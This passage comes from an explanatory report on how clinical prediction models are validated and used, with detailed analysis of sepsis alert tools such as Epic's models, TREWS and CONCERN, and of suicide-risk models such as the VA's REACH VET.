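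Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of them, and in 85% of these cases clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The researchers scored the first Epic model three times, each time leaving out more of its later predictions:

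| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order for a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. Leakage is probably not the only reason. Less information is available early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record when clinicians first acted, and 79 on meeting the criteria. The researchers also used each patient's highest score, so a patient who never had such an order had the whole stay to reach a high score, while a patient with sepsis had only until the first such order. The performance of a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The performance of Epic's model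 fell further, as one would expect if it had been relying on the orders.

A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published evidence that patients benefited. At least one randomised trial supports this claim.

The second Epic model's performance drops much less on this test. When Wong and colleagues moved the deadline earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the model's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 across the four hospital systems.

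### Calibration

AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk, but not whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. If a developer halved every risk in a set of accurate predictions, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a clinician who treats patients with a predicted risk above 10% would leave out those whose actual risk was between 10% and 20%.

A tool can underestimate risk when it moves to a new setting. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* (2022) describes a model that Dutch researchers built for general practice and then tested on 440 patients at a teaching hospital. Its two versions were good at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it (AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.84), but the hospital saw 1.4 to 1.5 times as many sepsis cases as they predicted. If the error was similar at every level of risk, a patient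 with a predicted risk of 15% had an actual risk of more than 20%. The hospital data also used an older definition of sepsis, which may explain some of the gap. If a check reveals this kind of error, statisticians can often correct it by rescaling the predictions with local data.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a well-validated tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% runs on 10,000 patients, 2% of whom will develop sepsis. It flags 160 of the 200 patients who will develop sepsis and misses the other 40. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 who will not. Clinicians see 1,140 flags, of which 14% are correct. If the same tool predicted an event a tenth as common, as suicide is in many groups of patients, less than 2% of its flags would be correct.

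Whether 14% is good enough depends on what the flag sets off. The decision threshold *p* is again *L*/(*L* + *P*), where *P* is the profit from a treatment the patient needed and *L* the loss from a needless one, so *L*/*P* = *p*/(1 − *p*). To judge the tool as a whole, add up the results for all *n* patients. If clinicians treat everyone the tool flags, the true positives (TP) bring a total profit of TP × *P* and the false positives (FP) a total loss of FP × *L*. Subtracting the loss from the profit, then dividing by *n* and by *P*, gives the tool's net benefit:

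net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm counts for one-ninth of a correct treatment. The net benefit is 0.016 − 0.098/9, or about +0.005, which is equivalent to correctly treating 51 more patients with no false alarms. At a threshold of 20%, each false alarm counts for a quarter of a correct treatment, and the net benefit falls to about −0.009. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, so the hospital would do better without the tool at that threshold.

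The two results are equal at a threshold of 14%, which is also the positive predictive value. Following any yes-or-no flag does more good than harm only if the share of flags that are correct exceeds the threshold. If a flag only leads a nurse to take another set of vital signs, a hospital might reasonably accept a threshold of 5%, which this tool would easily exceed. A flag that leads straight to strong antibiotics and several litres of fluid might need a threshold of 20%.

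A tool also has to beat the policy of treating everyone. At a threshold of 10%, this is easy because treating all 10,000 patients has a net benefit of −0.089. But if a precaution is so minor that its threshold is below about 0.5%, giving it to everyone would be better than relying on a tool that misses 40 patients.

### External validation

The most influential outside test of a sepsis tool was also done at Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first Epic model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. The AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the hospital's alert level, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its flags were right.

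Of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The net benefit formula counts every true positive as a gain, including patients whom clinicians were already treating. At a threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit is about +0.004 if all 843 count as gains and about −0.013 if only the 183 do. Even the lower figure may be too high, because an alert might not have led to earlier treatment for all 183.

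Testing a tool at one hospital cannot show how well it will work at others. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of the first model at nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other illnesses.

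Wong and colleagues found similar variation in the second model, even though each hospital system had adjusted it to its own past patients before switching it on. Their study covered 227,091 encounters. To make the results comparable, they set the alert level in each place so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Hospital system | AUROC | Alert level needed | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
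|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's alert level could therefore get far too many or far too few alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a larger share of its alerts were wrong than of Oregon's, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. At a decision threshold of 20%, following the alerts would have a net benefit in Oregon but do net harm at Michigan.

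The second model was better than the first at every site. But Epic advises against relying on its scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

The second model was in use at 731 hospitals by August 2025, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

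Researchers sometimes use the word "external" loosely. *Predicting sepsis prognosis using deep learning with routine biomarkers* presents a model trained on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients, and calls a test on 650 patients from MIMIC-IV external. Both databases come from the same hospital in Boston. Only the study's "internal" test, on 73 patients from the researchers' own emergency department, tried the model at a new site.

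### Silent running

A test on old records assumes that the tool would have had the same data at the time, but often it wouldn't have. A nurse may take a patient's blood pressure at 2 p.m. and enter it at 3 p.m., and the record will usually show 2 p.m. A hospital can find such problems by running the tool on live data without showing anyone the results.

In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Otles and colleagues tested a model at Michigan that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. The model's AUROC was 0.767 on live data, compared with 0.778 on the previous year's records. They traced most of this small drop to differences in how the hospital's systems supplied the data rather than to changes in the patients.

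Silent running also shows how many alerts staff would get, and when, before anyone has to respond to them. Because clinicians cannot see the scores, the tool does not influence the outcomes that researchers use to judge it. Wong and colleagues say that running both Epic models silently side by side would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so the researchers had to compare a visible second model with a first model running in the background.

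A silent test cannot show what clinicians will do with an alert, however long the test lasts. They may already know about the patient or be too busy to respond. Finding out requires a study in which clinicians see the alerts and researchers follow what happens to patients.

### Before-and-after studies and cohorts

Few developers measure what happens to patients or their treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviews 11 studies of machine-learning tools for sepsis in emergency care, and only three measured either.

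One of the three concerned COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that alerts nurses in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health. In a 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 patients with sepsis, most treated in the 705 days before the hospital switched the tool on and the rest in the 145 days after. With the tool on, the in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than the researchers' statistical model predicted from the earlier period, a relative fall of 17%. Staff also completed the recommended set of early sepsis treatments 5 percentage points more often.

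This was a before-and-after study, so anything else that changed when the tool arrived could have contributed to the results. The earlier period ran from January 2021 to December 2022 and included the worst of the Delta and Omicron waves of COVID-19. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients and for trends over time, but this may not have fully removed the effect of the pandemic. A new tool also tends to come with training and extra attention to sepsis, which may themselves help patients.

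The evidence for TREWS, a tool from Johns Hopkins University, comes from a cohort study, in which researchers followed patients without assigning them to groups. Adams and colleagues (2022) monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed the 6,877 with sepsis whom the tool had flagged before they received antibiotics. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts clinicians acted on within three hours than among those whose alerts went unaddressed.

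All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. A clinician may respond faster when the ward is well staffed or the diagnosis is obvious, and those patients might do better anyway. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how sick the patients were, but they could adjust only for what was in the record.

HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026), written when the FDA cleared TREWS in May, repeats the university's claim that the tool has cut deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals. The article names no comparison group. The figure is close to the 18.7% relative reduction in the 2022 cohort, but that study cannot show that TREWS caused the reduction.

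### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients staff get alerts about, so other differences between the groups should roughly even out. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014) describes a trial on eight wards in which alerts about some patients went to a rapid response team and alerts about others were hidden. The algorithm could identify patients at risk, but sending the alerts made almost no difference to how many patients moved to intensive care. Among the 571 patients, 17.8% of those whose alerts were sent and 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden moved there.

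Later trials in emergency departments had better results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, includes a trial at MetroHealth with 598 sepsis patients, in which the first Epic model put a flag in the patient's record and notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and the median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital in the next 28 rose from 22.5 to 24.1. A mediocre tool can apparently help if it makes somebody act quickly, although the trial cannot separate the flag's effect from the pharmacist's.

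The same review covers a trial in a Thai hospital, where a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Faster antibiotics are meant to save lives, but the trial, with 574 patients, was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths.

Two much larger trials appeared in 2024 and 2025. In SCREEN, Arabi and colleagues tested sepsis alerts on wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alerts used a simple rule rather than machine learning, and appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. At first the alerts ran silently on every ward. The researchers then made them visible on one group of wards after another, in random order (a stepped-wedge design).

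HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) gives the main result as a reduction in deaths, but according to Critical Care Reviews, the 15% reduction appeared only after statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, 3.2% of patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of the others.

There was good reason to adjust for differences between the groups. More wards had visible alerts as the trial went on, and it ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, so 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group. But the conclusion depends on the adjustment being right.

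The alerts may also have caused harm. After adjustment, patients in the alert group had 24% higher odds of an emergency call for cardiac or respiratory arrest, 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment, and 30% higher odds of a new *C. difficile* infection, which antibiotics can trigger. But they had fewer new infections with drug-resistant bacteria. Overall, SCREEN is encouraging, but its evidence that the alerts save lives is weaker than its size suggests.

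The other trial tested CONCERN, a machine-learning tool for predicting deterioration in general. The tool's main source of information is the clinician's suspicion. Nurses check a patient more often and write more notes when they are worried, often before the vital signs change much, and CONCERN uses these patterns to show the whole team a green, yellow or red icon. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* quotes the lead researcher, Sarah Rossetti, as saying the system would not work without nurses' expert judgment. Relying on clinicians' suspicion would be leakage in a tool meant to notice problems before any clinician does, but it is useful in CONCERN because a doctor may not know that a nurse is worried.

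*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the system's icon or not. The preprint, which *Nature Medicine* published as a paper in April 2025, covers 60,893 hospital stays. Patients in units with the icon had a 35.6% lower risk of death at any given time in their stay, after adjustment, and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. Their risk of an unplanned move to intensive care was 24.9% higher, which may mean that staff recognised trouble sooner.

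A 35.6% reduction is very large for an icon that doesn't interrupt anyone, and the way the researchers counted deaths may have enlarged it. They stopped following each patient at the first serious event, so the 181 deaths they counted with the icon and the 265 without it include only patients for whom death was that first event. They counted a patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there as a transfer. Since the icon led to more transfers, it could have lowered the death count by more than the number of lives it saved. Comparing all deaths in hospital, including those after a transfer, would show how much of the reduction came from this way of counting. The trial is still the strongest evidence so far that a machine-learning tool of this kind can change what happens to patients.

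No trial of this quality exists for the second Epic model. Wong and colleagues measured its accuracy but say its effect on deaths still needs study.

### Unequal error

A tool can be accurate on average and still fail some groups of patients. In the best-known case, which Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019, the problem began with the outcome the tool was trained to predict. American health systems used this commercial tool to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted each patient's future health spending, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

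The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The tool predicted spending about equally well for both groups. But about $1,800 less a year was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so the tool gave them lower scores. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. If the tool had given equally sick patients the same scores, the Black share of those who qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

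A check on the tool's accuracy would not have revealed this bias, because the tool was good at predicting what its developers had built it to predict. To find it, the researchers had to compare the scores with a separate measure of illness. When they worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

The data these tools use can also be biased. Many tools that predict deterioration use readings from pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through a fingertip. Sjoding and colleagues reported in 2020 that pulse oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

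Wong and colleagues compared the second Epic model's performance across age, sex, race and ethnicity groups and found no major differences beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. However, they counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had treated them for it. If clinicians overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the study would count those patients as free of sepsis, and the comparison would not reveal the problem.

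### Drift and predictions that change their own evidence

A tool's accuracy can change after a hospital installs it, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. This is called drift. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, daily alerts from the first Epic model rose by 43% across 24 American hospitals, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020. Tracking AUROC would not have given much warning, because the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, according to earlier work cited by Kamran and colleagues. A weekly count of alerts would have shown the change at once.

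Clinicians can also change the data used to test a tool by acting on its predictions. Suppose a tool correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 50% risk of sepsis, and early treatment prevents half of the cases. Only 25 patients develop sepsis, so the tool appears to have overestimated the risk twofold. If the developer retrains it on these records, it will give similar patients lower risk scores, and clinicians who trust those scores may stop treating them early.

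Researchers found a version of this problem long before hospitals used such tools widely. Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a model, trained on hospital records, that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well.

With sepsis, alerts can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 label, so the alert makes the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. In SCREEN, 60.3% of patients with a visible alert had blood cultures during their stay, compared with 49.9% of those with a hidden one, and 80.8% started new antibiotics, compared with 72.2%. Wong and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the second Epic model's accuracy.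 They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals adopted the model, which suggests that the effect was small. The hospitals had already been using alerts from the first model.

The danger is greatest when doctors respond to a bad prognosis by withholding treatment. If a tool predicts that a cardiac arrest patient will die, and doctors therefore withdraw life support, the patient dies and the prediction counts as correct. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can harm patients in this way and still discriminate well after deployment. They also point out that a model that is perfectly calibrated before and after deployment can't have changed any outcomes, so good calibration in use is not by itself a sign of success.

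One remedy is to keep hiding the alerts for a random share of patients, which preserves a fair comparison, but staff may find this hard to accept once they believe the tool saves lives. Another is to record every treatment that followed an alert and estimate what would have happened without the treatment, though the estimate depends on knowing why clinicians treated some patients and not others.

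### What the reporting standards ask for

Three guidelines cover different parts of this process. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model. Researchers who follow it report where their data came from, how they defined the outcome, chose the sample size and dealt with missing values, and how well the model performed, including any differences between groups of patients. They also report whether others can obtain the data and code, and whether patients helped to plan the research. Wong and colleagues followed it. The checklist covers only reporting, so a paper can meet every item and still describe a poor model.

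PROBAST+AI (Moons and colleagues, 2025) gives people who judge such studies 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. The questions are grouped under participants and data, predictors, outcome and analysis. Readers use the answers to decide how far to trust the results and whether they apply to the patients in question. The original 2019 PROBAST already included a question about whether any predictors were also part of the outcome's definition. A sepsis tool would fail on that point if it used antibiotic orders as a predictor and its definition of sepsis also required antibiotics.

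DECIDE-AI, which Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, applies when clinicians first use a tool on real patients, usually on a small scale and before a large trial. It has 17 reporting items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe who used the tool and what training they had, how it fitted into their work, what errors and harms occurred, and what the developers changed during the study. They should also report how often clinicians followed the tool's recommendations.

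## Predicting suicide and mental health crises

Suicide is much rarer than sepsis, which makes it harder to predict. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) reports an average of 179 suicides a month among the 6.3 million patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in five months of 2018. That is one patient in 35,000 each month, even though VA patients die by suicide about twice as often as adults who have never served.

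The records are also incomplete. A hospital record shows diagnoses, prescriptions and missed appointments, but rarely a divorce or a debt. It may not show that a patient died by suicide. McCarthy says in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that local VA staff report only about one in three suicides among patients in VA care, so researchers have to find the rest in national death records. A model also can't score people who never use the service. About half of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022 had received neither VA health care nor VA benefits, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025).

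A false alarm can also do far more harm than one about sepsis, because it may lead to detention.

Health systems build these models anyway because older methods miss so many people. McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides were among patients who had screened negative on a standard question about thoughts of death or self-harm. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018) calls traditional clinical detection of suicide risk "hardly better than chance".

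### How REACH VET finds and contacts patients

VA has run a programme called REACH VET at all its medical facilities since 2017. The original model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from a patient's record:

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₆₁*x*₆₁

Here *p* is the probability that the patient will die by suicide in the next 30 days. Each *x* is an item such as a recent suicide attempt, a diagnosis of bipolar disorder or the number of recent emergency visits. The developers estimated each weight, *b*, by comparing patients who had died by suicide with patients who had not. A weight of 0.7, for example, would double the odds of suicide for a patient with that item.

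An earlier version of the model had 381 variables. Ronald Kessler of Harvard cut them to 61 with a penalised regression, a method that shrinks the weights and drops variables that add little. He told Government Executive that accuracy rises as a model gains variables, then levels off and eventually falls. A model with too many variables fits coincidences, as Google Flu Trends did.

Every month, VA runs the model on everyone who has received VA care in the past two years, and each facility gets a list of the 0.1% of its patients with the highest scores. VA therefore fixes the number of flags in advance instead of setting a risk threshold, so the same score could put a veteran on the list at one hospital but not at another.

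A coordinator at the facility finds the right clinician for each veteran on the list. The clinician reviews the veteran's care, decides whether to add anything and gets in touch. Clinicians often add a safety plan, a written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. Matthew Miller, VA's director of suicide prevention, told Government Executive that the calls have no script, but a clinician might begin with "you've been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide". The clinician then offers help and asks what the veteran wants. By September 2021, staff had tried to reach 99% of the veterans on the list, and 89% of those attempts succeeded, according to McCarthy's figures. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads made it hard to follow up with people who didn't respond.

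VA switched to a new model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. Its developers combined several models, using 650 predictors and data from 2016 to 2019 on more than 7 million veterans, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. The new version includes military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, and no longer uses race or ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). The Fuller Project, a news organisation, had reported in 2024 that the original gave more weight to being a white man than to risk factors that mainly affect women. Oak Ridge says that version 2.0 identifies more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. VA's latest AI inventory, released in January 2026, still includes the programme, according to ExecutiveGov.

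### Does REACH VET save lives?

Patients enter the list when their records look worst, so many would improve without any help. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the programme with that improvement. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, dealt with this by taking three differences. They measured how each outcome changed from the six months before a flag to the six months after it. They subtracted the change among patients just below the cut-off, whose scores put them between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%. They then ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, made the same comparison, and subtracted that result.

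The study covered 173,313 people. REACH VET was associated with a 5-percentage-point fall in the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt, after adjustment for age and sex. The unadjusted fall was only 2 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Patients also had fewer psychiatric admissions, and those without a recent safety plan were more likely to get one. The researchers found no effect on suicide deaths.

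Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and again found no effect on deaths. They estimated an 8% lower risk of suicide at 24 months, but the data were compatible with anything from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over a year would require about 1.4 million patients, more than five times as many observations as they had.

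The programme may therefore prevent a few deaths that no study so far could detect. Dent and colleagues also suggest that it may work less well for the patients most likely to die. People who die by suicide tend to be older than people who survive an attempt, and they are more often male and use more lethal methods. VA staff conducted both evaluations, which concern the original model.

### How accurate are suicide models in general?

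In 2019, Belsher and colleagues published a systematic review in *JAMA Psychiatry* covering 17 studies, 64 models and more than 14 million people. Most of the models were good at ranking patients by risk. But for most of the models that predicted deaths, no more than 1% of the people flagged died by suicide. The researchers also simulated models with different levels of accuracy in different populations, and the positive predictive values stayed very low.

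Newer machine-learning methods have not solved the problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. In studies that followed a group of patients over time, the models flagged 45% of the people who died by suicide and correctly left 95% of the others unflagged. For self-harm that led to hospital treatment, the figures were 46% and 95%. The models had therefore classed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide as low risk.

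Some published results look much better because of how the researchers chose their patients. A case-control study might include 500 people who harmed themselves and 500 who did not, so half the sample has the outcome. Self-harm models had a pooled AUROC of 0.93 in case-control studies, compared with 0.80 in studies that followed patients over time. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

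A good way to see the effect of rarity is to keep the model's accuracy fixed and change the patients. Spittal and colleagues did this for a hypothetical model that is ten times as likely to flag someone who will have the event as someone who will not, slightly better than the pooled results:

| Event within a year | How common it is | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
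| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 16.9% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 65.6% |

A clinician deciding whether a patient can go home needs to know the risk over the coming days or weeks, so the last two rows are less useful than they look. Only 2.1% of patients harm themselves in the four weeks after leaving a psychiatric hospital. At that rate, even a model twice as discriminating as the one in the table would be right about only 30% of the people it flagged.

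### NICE's advice and the case for using models

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE advises staff not to use risk assessment tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. Instead, it says a mental health professional should talk with every patient about why the self-harm happened and what help the patient needs.

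Spittal and colleagues see no reason to change that advice for machine learning, because it is about as accurate as the old questionnaires. They also worry that a low score can falsely reassure staff. Several treatments reduce repeated self-harm, including cognitive behavioural therapy and safety planning, and hospitals can offer them without ranking patients by risk.

Supporters of the models reply that a health system with millions of patients needs a way to choose whom to ask first. Colin Walsh, who led the development of a suicide model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, told HealthITAnalytics (*Machine Learning Uses EHR Data to Predict Suicide Attempt Risk*) that his hospital could ask hundreds or even thousands of people about suicidal thoughts, but not the millions who visit each year. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide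 Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports the model's results on live data from 77,973 patients. In the highest-risk group, one person in 271 returned for treatment of a suicide attempt, which Walsh compared to the yield of screening for some cancers.

Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation that also supports using the models. It suggested that a programme of calls and follow-up could be cost-effective if a model with a specificity of 95% identified at least 17% of cases, and that cognitive behavioural therapy could be cost-effective if the model identified 36%. In their own pooled result, models identified 45% of cases, which is above both thresholds. They object that most people who needed help would still not get it.

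The strength of that objection depends on what happens to the people who aren't flagged. NICE's guideline covers patients who have already harmed themselves and are with a clinician, so a hospital can assess all of them, and using a score to turn some away would do harm. REACH VET picks about 6,000 people a month from a population of millions, and nobody would otherwise have called most of those it picks. GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, points out that the programme is also meant to work alongside other ways of finding veterans at risk. NICE's advice and a programme of extra phone calls are compatible as long as no one loses care because of a low score.

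Even then, the calls may be going to the wrong people. Kessler, who refined the original model, told Government Executive that the 0.1% of patients it ranks at highest risk account for only 2% to 3% of suicides among VA patients. He said that using a different model only for veterans who had recently been in hospital would reach three times as many of the people who die by suicide for the same money.

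### Predicting a crisis within 28 days

Mental health crises are much more common than suicides, which makes them a more promising target for prediction. In *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records*, Garriga, Mas and colleagues (2022) used the records of 17,122 patients in Birmingham and Solihull, England, from 2012 to 2018. They counted a crisis whenever a patient urgently needed services, such as an emergency assessment or a hospital bed, after at least a week without such a need. On average, 4% of patients began a crisis in any 28-day period.

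The model builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it. It updates every patient's risk weekly from 104 items, such as the number of past crises, missed appointments and the time since the last unplanned contact. It had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for simple rules that imitated how local doctors judged risk. At a specificity of 85%, it caught 58% of crises. If 4% of patients were heading for a crisis, about 14% of its flags would be right.

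The model depends heavily on recent records. Its AUROC fell to 0.62 for patients with no new records for at least a year, some of whom may have dropped out of care as they became more ill.

The researchers then tried the model with 60 clinicians in four community teams for six months from November 2018. Every two weeks, each team received a list of the 25 patients with the highest risk. The clinicians found the predictions useful for managing their caseload or reducing the risk of a crisis in 64% of cases. In 13% of cases, they decided to phone or visit someone they would not otherwise have contacted. In most other cases, they were already managing the risk.

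The clinicians disagreed with only 7% of the predictions, yet rated 38% of the patients on these high-risk lists as low risk. They may have agreed that a patient was at higher risk than others without thinking a crisis was likely, or been reluctant to contradict the software. The study had no comparison group and relied on clinicians' opinions, so it can't show whether the lists prevented any crises.

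Other parts of the English health service use a similar tool. *Derivation and Validation of the Management and Supervision Tool (MaST)* (Patel, Oram and colleagues, 2022) describes software that draws on data from six NHS trusts to identify patients likely to need a psychiatric bed or crisis care within 28 days. Staff can use such a tool to plan their visits without having to predict who will attempt suicide.

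### Pop-up alerts at Vanderbilt

Clinicians also have to notice a prediction for it to help. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025) reports a randomised trial of two ways to show Vanderbilt's predictions to doctors in neurology clinics, which did not routinely ask every patient about suicide. In one group, a pop-up alert interrupted the doctor's work, while in the other, the same information appeared in the patient's record without interrupting.

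The trial included 561 patients and 596 visits. Doctors assessed the patient's suicide risk in person after 42% of the pop-ups but only 4% of the passive alerts. The rate with pop-ups was also higher than the clinics' screening rate in the previous year.

This is good evidence that a passive alert for suicide risk is easy to ignore. But the trial measured whether doctors asked about suicide, not whether asking helped, and it was far too small to detect a difference in suicide attempts. The researchers call for larger trials that compare pop-ups with ordinary care and measure the burden on staff. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* explains that this burden depends on the alert threshold, how often the same patient triggers an alert, and how many of the risks clinicians already know about.

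The usual assessment may stop when a patient skips the question about suicidal thoughts or answers no. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a larger trial designed to find the people this process misses by adding a risk model to it in three American health systems. Models can also be used to choose who gets preventive training or therapy. *SAFEGUARD* (2026) describes such a system for the US military, where universal programmes have had mixed results.

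### From a phone call to detention

Much depends on what a REACH VET flag leads to, because most of the patients flagged by the original model neither attempted suicide nor died by it within 30 days. Harris and colleagues report that the model flagged 6,276 patients in an average month. Within 30 days, about 325 of them (5.2%) attempted suicide or died by it, including three or four who died (0.05% of those flagged).

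Some of those 5,951 may have attempted suicide later, and a call from VA may have prevented attempts by others, although Harris and colleagues think that this effect was small. Results were similar for deaths over a longer follow-up. Of 30,288 patients whom the programme flagged in 2017 and 2018, 84 died by suicide within six months, so more than 99.7% did not.

A phone call is easy to justify on these numbers. Suppose a call does 100 times as much good for someone about to attempt suicide as it does harm to someone who is not. Calling is then worthwhile if the chance of an attempt is above 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%, and a flag is right 5.2% of the time. This assumes that the call works, which the evidence on deaths does not establish.

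If VA had detained everyone on the list, it would have detained about 18 people who did not attempt suicide in the next month for each one who did. Even if a needless detention did only a fifth as much harm as a justified one did good, detaining everyone would be justified only if at least 17% of the flags were right, more than three times the actual share. Mass detention also would not have prevented most suicides, because 98% of the people who died by suicide that month were not on the list.

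### What an examination adds

English law does not allow detention on a score alone. The patient must have a mental disorder serious enough to warrant detention in hospital, and it must be necessary for the patient's own health or safety or to protect other people. Both doctors who recommend detention must have personally examined the patient, and the High Court ruled in 2021 that a video call does not count. The Mental Health Act 2025, which the government is bringing into force in stages, will tighten the test by requiring doctors to consider whether serious harm may result, how likely it is and how soon it would occur.

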